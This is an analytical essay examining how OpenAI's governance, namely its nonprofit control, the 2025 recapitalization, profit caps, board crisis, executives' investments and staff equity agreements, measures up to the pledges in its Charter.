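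The Pentagon agreement fits the pledge less well. OpenAI and the Pentagon settled, in private and in a hurry, how the American military could use some of the most capable AI in the world. Congress had no part in the deal, and the public has seen only extracts. OpenAI could fairly reply that the Pentagon answers to an elected president.

### Whether access disperses power

OpenAI's main reply to worries about its size is that it gives AI away or sells it cheaply. Wide access shrinks the advantage that a few people would have if only they could use powerful AI. This argument has some merit, since a tenant who can get decent legal advice for free is less at the mercy of a landlord who has lawyers.

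Equal access to AI does not give people equal power. A tenant can use a chatbot, while the Pentagon has OpenAI's engineers working beside its staff. People with more money can also run more copies of a model for longer, so a landlord may gain more than a tenant.

A deeper objection is that OpenAI provides its users with a service it can withdraw. It sets prices and limits, and it can close accounts. Altman also foresees periods when OpenAI will have "to trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which could mean that users lose abilities they had come to depend on. Electricity customers depend on their supplier too, but regulators usually limit when the supplier can cut them off.

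Competition is the best limit on OpenAI's power to decide who can use AI. A user whom OpenAI cuts off can go to Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same contract terms. But competition also weakens the Charter's pledge against harmful uses. When Anthropic held out for stricter terms, the Pentagon quickly signed with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Because the government could turn to other labs, no single lab could dictate to it, but each lab's refusal also did less to restrain what the government does.

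OpenAI can enforce its red lines against the Pentagon only because it runs the models and can switch them off, but the same control gives it power over everyone else who uses them. If it let people download its best models, it could no longer take them away, even from people using them to do harm. OpenAI has mostly chosen to keep control, which makes the pledge against harmful uses easier to keep but leaves the pledge about power dependent on how OpenAI behaves. Altman promised to be transparent about when and why its principles change, so users would hear about such a decision but would not take part in it.

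## The primary fiduciary duty to humanity

OpenAI's users have no say in how it uses its power, but one sentence in the Charter seems to protect them: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." If OpenAI owed humanity the duty a trustee owes a child whose inheritance she manages, it would have to act for the public even when doing so cost its investors money.

### What a fiduciary owes

Fiduciaries owe a duty of loyalty, which bars them from using their position for their own gain, and a duty of care, which requires them to find out the relevant facts before deciding. Courts can be very strict about loyalty. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, gives the example of *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who leased and developed a property together. As the lease was ending, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard.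 The court held that Salmon had breached his duty because the offer had come to him through the partnership.

In an ordinary company, directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach them. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and nobody may take its profits as an owner. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose. Donors and the people a charity exists to help usually cannot sue, so holding directors to that purpose falls mainly to state attorneys general.

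Humanity is an unusual beneficiary even by the standards of charities, because it can neither sue nor give permission. Salmon could have avoided the case by telling Meinhard about the offer and letting him share in it, but OpenAI has no equivalent way to ask humanity for permission to, for example, give Microsoft more than a quarter of the company.

Humanity's interests also conflict. Suppose OpenAI had a model that was very good at designing drugs but could also help someone design a pathogen. People dying now would gain most from an early release, but everyone would bear the risk, including people not yet born. A trustee with several beneficiaries has to treat them impartially, but a will normally specifies who gets what. The Charter has no such terms, so OpenAI could defend almost any decision as loyalty to some part of humanity. Latsonas finds it hard to see how such a broad duty could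 "constrain, discipline, or bind at all".

### Legal duty or moral commitment

A company cannot create a fiduciary duty to humanity just by announcing one on its website. Directors' legal duties come mainly from their office and the corporation's founding documents.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have a legal duty close to the one in the Charter. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation commits it to the mission. In its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also accepted that the nonprofit's board owes fiduciary duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce that requirement, according to Obsolete, a newsletter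 about AI and capitalism.

The legal duty covers fewer people than the Charter's sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" suggests. In April 2018, "our" meant a small nonprofit whose directors owed their loyalty to a public purpose. The sentence is still on OpenAI's website, but most of what people now call OpenAI is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose directors also have duties to shareholders. The sentence is therefore roughly true as law for the nonprofit's few directors when they act for the nonprofit, but it is at most a moral commitment for everyone else at OpenAI.

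Calling the duty to humanity "primary" implies that OpenAI has other duties that come after it. In 2018 OpenAI had no investors to whom it might owe anything, but it acquired some within a year.

### Investors who agreed to come second

OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019 because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff. The company was a limited partnership, and the nonprofit ran it as the general partner. Investors and employees were limited partners, who could share in the profits but not in the control. Delaware lets partnerships change fiduciary duties by contract, so OpenAI could rank the public above the owners, which is much harder to do in an ordinary corporation.

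All of OpenAI's investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The paperwork opened with a warning in a big purple box. OpenAI also told investors that it might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research, as its lawyers later explained in a 2025 letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta.

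These agreements protected directors who put humanity first, because investors had accepted in advance that they might lose out. But the agreements gave the public no right to complain if directors favored investors instead.

The caps on returns were the financial side of the same promise. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor. In the first round the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Everything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

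OpenAI designed the profit caps for a company that had built AGI and was taking in a large part of the world's income. They would have made no difference to a moderately successful company. Altman said in 2020 that a company with AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning all the value anyone could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to *Not for Private Gain*, the 2025 open letter to the attorneys general. Six months later the nonprofit's directors tried to act on their own judgement against the wishes of nearly everyone with a financial stake in the company.

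### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this made its job harder, but they gave no examples.

The best-known evidence of what the directors thought they owed is an open letter by OpenAI staff who opposed them. The staff wrote that the directors had told the company's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This is a fair reading of the Charter, though it sounds reckless for a company director. OpenAI said in the Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others to build beneficial AGI. The directors of a charity have no duty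 to keep its subsidiary in business if closing it would serve the charity's purpose better.

After the board fired Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. If they had gone and OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have acquired much of its expertise without any cap on profits or duty to humanity. OpenAI's founders had started the nonprofit to stop Google from reaching a similar position. A director who cared only about the mission could therefore have voted to bring Altman back.

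Investors had little legal power. Not For Private Gain cites a Reuters report of 20 November that some were considering suing the board. But they had signed away any right to expect that profit would come first, and even Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. In practice, Microsoft had a great deal of power because it supplied OpenAI's computers and could hire its staff.

Altman was back as chief executive within five days of his removal, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders later argued that employees had backed Altman to protect their financial stakes. OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support for that outrageous claim". Their reply goes too far, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. But employees could have wanted the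 money and also believed the company was better off with Altman, and the letter they signed cannot show which mattered more.

The directors seem to have done better on loyalty than on care. Toner and McCauley had no shares in OpenAI and gained nothing financially from dismissing Altman. But the board does not seem to have planned for the obvious reactions of the staff and Microsoft. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety.

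Toner and McCauley drew the broader lesson in *The Economist* in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One episode that the board handled badly is not enough to establish that, but it does show that the directors could have an undisputed legal right to put the mission first and still be unable to use it, because they could not run an AI laboratory without its staff or computers.

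OpenAI's lawyers wrote in 2025 that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever" from the crisis. They pointed to five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. These changes probably made the board more competent, but they did not make it less dependent on the people it was supposed to overrule.

### The restructuring of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Former employees, charities and legal experts objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already looking into the plan. On 5 May 2025 the board announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In the same announcement, Altman said OpenAI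 would replace the capped-profit structure with one in which "everyone has stock".

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public benefit, the interests of people its conduct affects and the financial interests of its shareholders. Latsonas compares this to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to save a library but has also promised her backers a profit, so every dollar she gives the library is a dollar they do not get. Delaware's courts have not yet ruled on what counts as a proper balance, so directors have a lot of freedom.

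The attorneys general insisted on an exception. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

| | Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | PBC since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | The mission, in every decision | Nothing in particular | The mission on safety and security; a balance elsewhere |
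| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company | Only the powers of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove the PBC's directors; can block unsafe releases |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Power over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

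On safety, the new rule is stricter than the Charter because it allows only the mission to count, whereas a *primary* duty to humanity would leave room for lesser duties to investors. Outside safety, it is weaker because the mission is one of several interests and has no priority over the others.

Much therefore depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues. These surely include releasing a model that could help someone make a weapon, but not setting the price of ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain regretted that lobbying probably falls outside the rule, although OpenAI could do a lot for or against safety by supporting or opposing a law. The group still judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December proposal. It was right about control, because the nonprofit could not have stopped a dangerous release under that proposal.

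If WilmerHale was right that the dispute behind the 2023 crisis was about trust and not safety, the PBC's directors would have to consider shareholders' interests under the present rules before dismissing a chief executive for the same reason. The nonprofit's board could still replace those directors for the sake of the mission, but nearly all of its members also sit on the PBC's board.

Shareholders can now remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27% of the company at the closing, and other investors and employees held 47%. On those figures, the other shareholders would have needed Microsoft's votes to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes.

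### What the nonprofit gave up

The recapitalization also changed who gets the money if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. Let *V* be the value of the company and *C* the total that investors and employees could claim under their caps. Once all the caps had been reached, the old structure gave the nonprofit everything else, or roughly *V* − *C*. The new structure gives it 0.26*V*, leaving aside the warrant. The two are equal when

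*V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, so 0.74*V* = *C*, and *V* ≈ 1.35*C*.

The nonprofit does better under the new structure than under the old one only below that point. Past the caps, it used to receive all of each extra dollar of value, and it now receives 26 cents.

OpenAI has never published the caps, so nobody outside can calculate *C*. For illustration, suppose that it was $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit held 2% of the company before the caps took effect:

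| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share, old structure | Nonprofit's share, new structure, before the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The conclusion depends heavily on *C*. If *C* was only $300 billion, the break-even value was about $405 billion, and the nonprofit was worse off on the day of the recapitalization, when OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. If *C* was $3 trillion, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $4 trillion before the nonprofit lost anything.

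Whether the nonprofit does better under the new structure also depends on how likely a huge success is. If *C* is still $1 trillion and OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion, the nonprofit does better on average only if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome is below about 2%. Few people at OpenAI would put the chance that low.

The warrant makes up some of the difference. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the nonprofit will receive additional shares, with the number increasing as the price rises. OpenAI has not disclosed how many. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company reached a value of $5 trillion. In the example above, the shortfall at that value is $2.7 trillion.

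Some critics have put the loss much higher. *Obsolete* used estimates by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, under which AGI would make OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of this under the caps, whereas a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares. The dollar figures are only as reliable as the assumption that one company could capture so much of the value of AGI.

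Altman rejected that assumption. He wrote that the caps made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Obsolete replied that in such a world the caps would never take effect, so investors would have no reason to want them removed. The objection is good but incomplete, because investors may also dislike a structure that is hard to value. OpenAI's lawyers complained that the old structure did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand" shares.

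OpenAI has a better argument about timing. A charity that wants to prepare society for AGI needs money before AGI arrives, but under the caps, the nonprofit would have received large sums only after an enormous success that might never come. In its account of a talk by two of its executives, Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI stressed that the nonprofit could start using its resources immediately.

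Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution, which could affect its decisions about releasing models. The incentive is not entirely new, because the nonprofit stood to gain even more from a very high valuation under the old structure. But its claim on above-cap profits had no deadline, whereas the warrant rewards only growth within 15 years.

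### The right to govern AGI

Besides money, the nonprofit lost the right to govern AGI. In his 2023 Senate testimony, Altman said that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft had no rights to AGI, so the nonprofit would have been free to keep it off the market. *Not for Private Gain* suggested that the nonprofit could also have subsidised access to AGI or even handed it over to a government body.

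Microsoft's new terms of October 2025 removed that freedom. Fortune reported that Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the expert panel verified AGI, whichever came first. In the same deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and its claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

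Suppose OpenAI builds an AGI that passes every safety test. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit's directors could have decided to supply it at cost to every country because they thought this was best for humanity. Now the PBC's directors would choose the customers and the price, and they would have to weigh shareholders' interests in doing so. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could block the release if the AGI was dangerous, but not because it was too expensive for most of the world.

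OpenAI put the Charter's sentence about fiduciary duty under "Broadly distributed benefits", not "Long-term safety", and the sentence is mostly about who benefits. The attorneys general, by contrast, preserved the mission's priority on questions of safety.

The old right may have been worth less than it sounded. The board could not make its dismissal of Altman last, and taking AGI away from investors and employees who had spent years paying for it and building it would have been far more drastic. Not For Private Gain called the loss of the right "poignant" but accepted that such a right would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

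### The case for raising the money

In its defence, OpenAI argues that it cannot fulfil its duty to humanity if it cannot afford to build AGI. Its lawyers told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that Google had committed $75 billion to AI in 2025 and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion. They wrote that many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds had declined because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

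Donations could not have covered OpenAI's costs, so it needed outside capital. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion in a single round (OpenAI, 2026).

The claim that the caps had to be removed is less certain. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago quoted by Obsolete, argued that a limit of 100 times the original investment "does not really constrain" a company's ability to raise funds. But OpenAI had expected to give later investors lower caps, and an investor who bought in at a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars might well have reached one. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, approved the last $22.5 billion of its investment when the recapitalization went ahead, which supports OpenAI's account of what investors were demanding.

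The restructuring could also have left the nonprofit richer by making the company more valuable. Suppose that under the old structure OpenAI would have been worth $2 trillion, with capped claims of $1 trillion, leaving the nonprofit the remaining $1 trillion. For a 26% stake to be worth as much, OpenAI would have to be worth about $3.85 trillion, so the extra capital would have to nearly double its value. That is possible in an industry where spending on computing matters so much, but OpenAI has not published any calculation showing that it expected this.

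### The nonprofit's stake and plans for a stock market listing

By the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, valued its holdings at $167 billion, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The figures come from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). On paper, the Foundation has more assets than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation.

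The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put its grants for 2025 at about $41 million, or roughly 0.025% of its holdings. But it had held the new shares for only two months, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. In October 2025, Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI, but gave no timetable.

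The Foundation's stake is probably worth more now. If all of the $122 billion raised in March went to new shares and the Foundation bought none, its 26% would have shrunk to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion at the new valuation.

A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft listing documents with the US securities regulator but had not decided on the timing (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The Foundation would not lose control by selling, because its power to appoint the PBC's directors comes from a special class of shares, not from its 26%. Under the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the special shares.

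A listing would add to the pressure on directors to serve shareholders. EconoTimes reported that by early December 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, and its results for the quarter were running nearly 20% below its own projections. A listed company has to explain such figures to its shareholders every three months.

A stock market listing would also let more of those shareholders sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance its different interests properly only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, which at OpenAI's March valuation would be worth about $17 billion. Once a PBC is listed, $2 million worth is enough. Someone who wanted OpenAI to take its mission more seriously could buy that many shares and sue, and so could a hedge fund that thought OpenAI was taking it too seriously.

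## Conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to "diligently act to minimize" any conflicts of interest, whether among its staff or its stakeholders, that might get in the way of benefiting everyone. Insiders who stand to gain personally are harder to guard against than a hedge fund that buys OpenAI's shares and openly seeks a return, because insiders are supposed to be deciding for humanity.

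A person has a conflict of interest when they must decide on someone else's behalf and also have a personal stake, or a duty to a third party, that could reasonably sway them. Having a conflict is not misconduct. A town councillor who owns a field has a conflict as soon as the town considers buying it for a school, however honest she is. She can disclose the conflict to the council, or abstain by leaving the room for the discussion and the vote, which is called recusal. She can also remove the conflict by selling the field to someone unconnected with her before the council discusses the purchase.

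Minimizing conflicts of interest most naturally means removing them. Disclosing a conflict doesn't reduce it, and only lets other people allow for it. Abstaining protects a single decision, provided the conflicted person's colleagues are willing to displease them. But OpenAI made this promise in the same sentence in which it said it expected to need substantial resources, and people who supply money or work usually want something in return, so it cannot have meant to remove every conflict. A fair reading is that OpenAI should avoid the conflicts it doesn't need, reduce the ones it can, and rely on abstention and disclosure only for the rest.

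### The voting rule of 2019 and what replaced it

The capped-profit company began with two rules that fit this reading. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission, including payouts to them. OpenAI listed eight directors in March 2019, so at most three could have held stakes, leaving at least five eligible to vote on a payout.

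The rule covered only stakes in OpenAI's company, so a director who owned part of a supplier could still vote on that supplier's contract. OpenAI also did not say who would decide which votes involved a conflict, or whether the rule covered Reid Hoffman, a director whose charitable foundation was one of the first investors.

A general conflict-of-interest policy had to cover all other conflicts. OpenAI said in an early tax filing that it enforced the policy by having the nonprofit's secretary remind directors and officers of it once a year and answer their questions. OpenAI announced a stricter policy after the 2023 board crisis, but the board gave few details (Tong and Tiwary, 2024).

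As part of its October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI agreed to a different set of safeguards in its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest "that could compromise their judgment". The PBC's board decides who qualifies. OpenAI must also have "robust" conflict policies, and only independent directors may sit on the PBC's committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties to each from the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers.

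The new test is broader, because a stake in a supplier can now count against a director. It is also much more open to interpretation. In 2019 a director either had a stake or did not, and those who did lost their vote. The memorandum does not limit how many directors may own shares or stop those directors from voting. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations provides that owning the company's shares does not, by itself, give a director a conflict when weighing the mission against profit. OpenAI's conflict policy may be stricter, but OpenAI has not published it. In a September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation that the three committees existed.

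### Executives' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers and partners

Altman's investments can create conflicts of interest even though he holds no direct equity in OpenAI. Having no shares seems to fit the Charter's promise, since he gains nothing directly when the company puts profit before the mission. But he has made a fortune, which Forbes puts at $4 billion, by investing in other companies, and some of them do business with OpenAI. Shares in these suppliers can reward him for particular contracts, even ones that are bad for OpenAI, whereas shares in OpenAI would have rewarded him for its overall success.

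The best evidence about Altman's holdings comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit, in which the jury rejected Musk's claims (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*). On 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had dealt with OpenAI, with their values at the end of 2025. The largest were in Helion, a company trying to build a fusion power plant, and the payments company Stripe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

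| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | $1.7 billion | 2024 agreement on future electricity; talks on a larger deal in 2026 |
| Stripe | $633 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing deal worth about $10 billion |
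| Reddit | Sold; worth over $600 million when it went public in 2024 | Content partnership, May 2024 |

The size of a contract is a poor guide to how serious the conflict is. Cerebras has by far the biggest contract in the table, but Altman's stake in it was less than a thousandth of his fortune. Helion had no revenue, but his stake in it made up about two-thirds of the total stated value of the holdings.

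An OpenAI investment in Helion could also have added about $9 billion to Altman's wealth on paper. Investors had valued Helion at $5.4 billion, so his $1.7 billion stake implies that he owned a little under a third of it. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. At that price, his share would have been worth about $11 billion.

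This proposal comes from a newspaper report, not from testimony, and OpenAI seems not to have gone ahead with it. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese summary of American reporting, attributed this to strong objections inside the company. It also reported that Thrive Capital, a major OpenAI investor, put money into Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion.

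Altman's main answer is that he recused himself. He testified at trial that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion made their 2024 agreement, and that he did not sign it. Axios' *OpenAI in talks with local fusion startup Helion* (2024) had already mentioned his recusal two years earlier. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the companies discussed a larger deal. He had also left the board of Oklo, a nuclear reactor company, in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*.

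Altman's departure from Helion's board removed one conflict, since he no longer owed a duty to both companies. However, Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman quit Helion's board amid partnership plans* (2026) reports that he acknowledged he would keep a financial interest and "still be recused from negotiations". The recusal also came late. Altman testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. His interest may have mattered most in that earlier decision about whom to negotiate with. In his defence, few companies claim to be close to selling fusion power, and Microsoft signed its own agreement with Helion in 2023. Executives who know an industry also often introduce suppliers from it.

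Whether recusal works also depends on who decides instead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed in court that he too had stakes in Cerebras and Helion, The American Bazaar reported. According to the House committee's letter, he also owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. Handing Altman's decisions to Brockman would therefore do little to remove the conflict. More junior staff know whose investment they are discussing, and the Journal reported that some avoided an internal chat channel about Helion because they worried that their comments might end up in court.

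Altman answered differently about Reddit. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations over the partnership, a data deal that GeekWire put at $200 million. Altman replied that the board was to approve any final terms and that he had "other people in the room". He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", but negotiating with others present is not recusal in the usual sense. He was describing board approval, which is a real safeguard. Delaware courts give it a lot of weight when the directors are disinterested and know about the conflict, but it does little to inform the board about deals that nobody brings to it.

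The court evidence establishes what Altman owned, which of those companies dealt with OpenAI and how he describes his own part, but not that OpenAI paid too much. *OpenAI Report Card*, an unfavourable review of the first year after the recapitalization, goes further and calls the transactions "a pattern of self-dealing". It lists Adam D'Angelo, a director, as another Cerebras shareholder and puts the Cerebras contract at $20 billion, twice the Reuters figure. Self-dealing would mean that insiders used their positions to get OpenAI to do business for their own benefit. The holdings are a good reason to ask whether they did, but the answer depends on prices and alternatives that OpenAI has not made public.

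The Charter's promise covers "stakeholders" as well as employees, and OpenAI's investors have conflicts on a larger scale. Microsoft profits as a shareholder when OpenAI spends less on computing and as a supplier when it spends more. Wallstreetcn, summarising The Information's account of OpenAI's draft listing documents, reported that 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, a category that includes large investors. Some of this was probably unavoidable, because few companies can supply computing in the quantities OpenAI needs.

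### The congressional and state inquiries

James Comer, the House committee's Republican chairman, signed a letter to OpenAI on 8 May 2026. The committee wants to know whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they hold shares. It asked OpenAI to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on the audit committee that reviews conflicts involving directors and officers, and every conflict policy since 2015.

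Four days after the letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents before the company lists its shares. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*, they worry that state pension funds and small savers would end up owning OpenAI automatically through index funds. The SEC declined to comment. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes a larger inquiry by 42 attorneys general, which is about user safety, data and children, not conflicts of interest.

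Neither the letter to Altman nor the letter to the SEC contains findings. *OpenAI Report Card* cited both around the anniversary of the October 2025 agreement and mentioned no result from either. A stock market listing may reveal more than Congress does, because companies that go public in the United States have to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. OpenAI has already filed a draft IPO filing, but it is confidential. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected closer scrutiny of such dealings to follow.

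### Staff equity and the exit agreements

Almost any company that pays its staff in shares gives them a reason to want the share price to rise. At OpenAI, this means the researchers who judge whether a model is safe can lose money if they delay its release. Under the 2019 structure, an employee whose equity had reached its cap would have gained nothing more from putting profit first. Few employees can have come close to the cap, but it limited the conflict in principle.

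Since the recapitalization, staff have held ordinary shares with no limit. OpenAI says it needs the new structure to "attract and retain the talent" for its mission, and its rivals offer researchers enormous sums. Brockman's shares, about 3.5% of the company, were worth about $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Brockman is no longer a director, so the rules on independent directors do not apply to him.

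OpenAI's staff have mostly sold their shares through deals that the company arranges with outside investors. In one such deal, in October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Arranging these sales gives OpenAI power over anyone who owns its shares, including former employees.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox how OpenAI had used that power. Departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

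Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should not have been in the documents, that he had not known about it and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Other clauses let it bar former employees from share sales, which could make their shares nearly worthless to them even if the shares were not cancelled. Altman may have signed without reading closely, as executives often do, but he was responsible for the terms either way. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

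This was a serious failure under the Charter even though nobody lost their shares. The public depends on people inside OpenAI to report dangers that outsiders cannot see, and the agreements gave them a large financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had written into its contracts a conflict of interest that the Charter committed it to minimise. It had announced its whistleblower hotline two months before the story broke.

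### Two boards with nearly the same directors

The last kind of conflict can arise without personal gain. Most of the directors sit on the boards of both the PBC and the Foundation, but outside safety and security, only the PBC role requires them to weigh shareholders' interests.

OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way "to avoid fragmented governance". Shared directors also know what the company is doing because they attend the PBC's meetings, whereas a separate board might learn of problems late. Companies often put the same people on the boards of a parent and its subsidiary, and this does little harm when the parent owns the whole subsidiary, because their interests are the same. But outside shareholders owned 74% of the PBC after the recapitalization, so its interests can differ from the Foundation's.

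The memorandum with California addresses this by requiring at least two directors who serve only the Foundation. At the start, the only one was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. In July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its own board and made him a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

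Christiano's appointment met the requirement about six weeks early. OpenAI had originally said that an existing director would give up their PBC seat, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards. Instead, it added a newcomer. The two bankers raised the number of people on both boards from seven to nine, out of eleven Foundation directors.

Christiano is nevertheless a significant choice, because he has spent years arguing that advanced AI could be catastrophic and has also joined the Safety and Security Committee. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who works with Not For Private Gain, lists the committee's four previous members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If they have all stayed, three of its five members also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano has a conflict of his own, because he still advises the US government's centre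 for testing AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation did not say whether he has kept any equity from his years as an employee.

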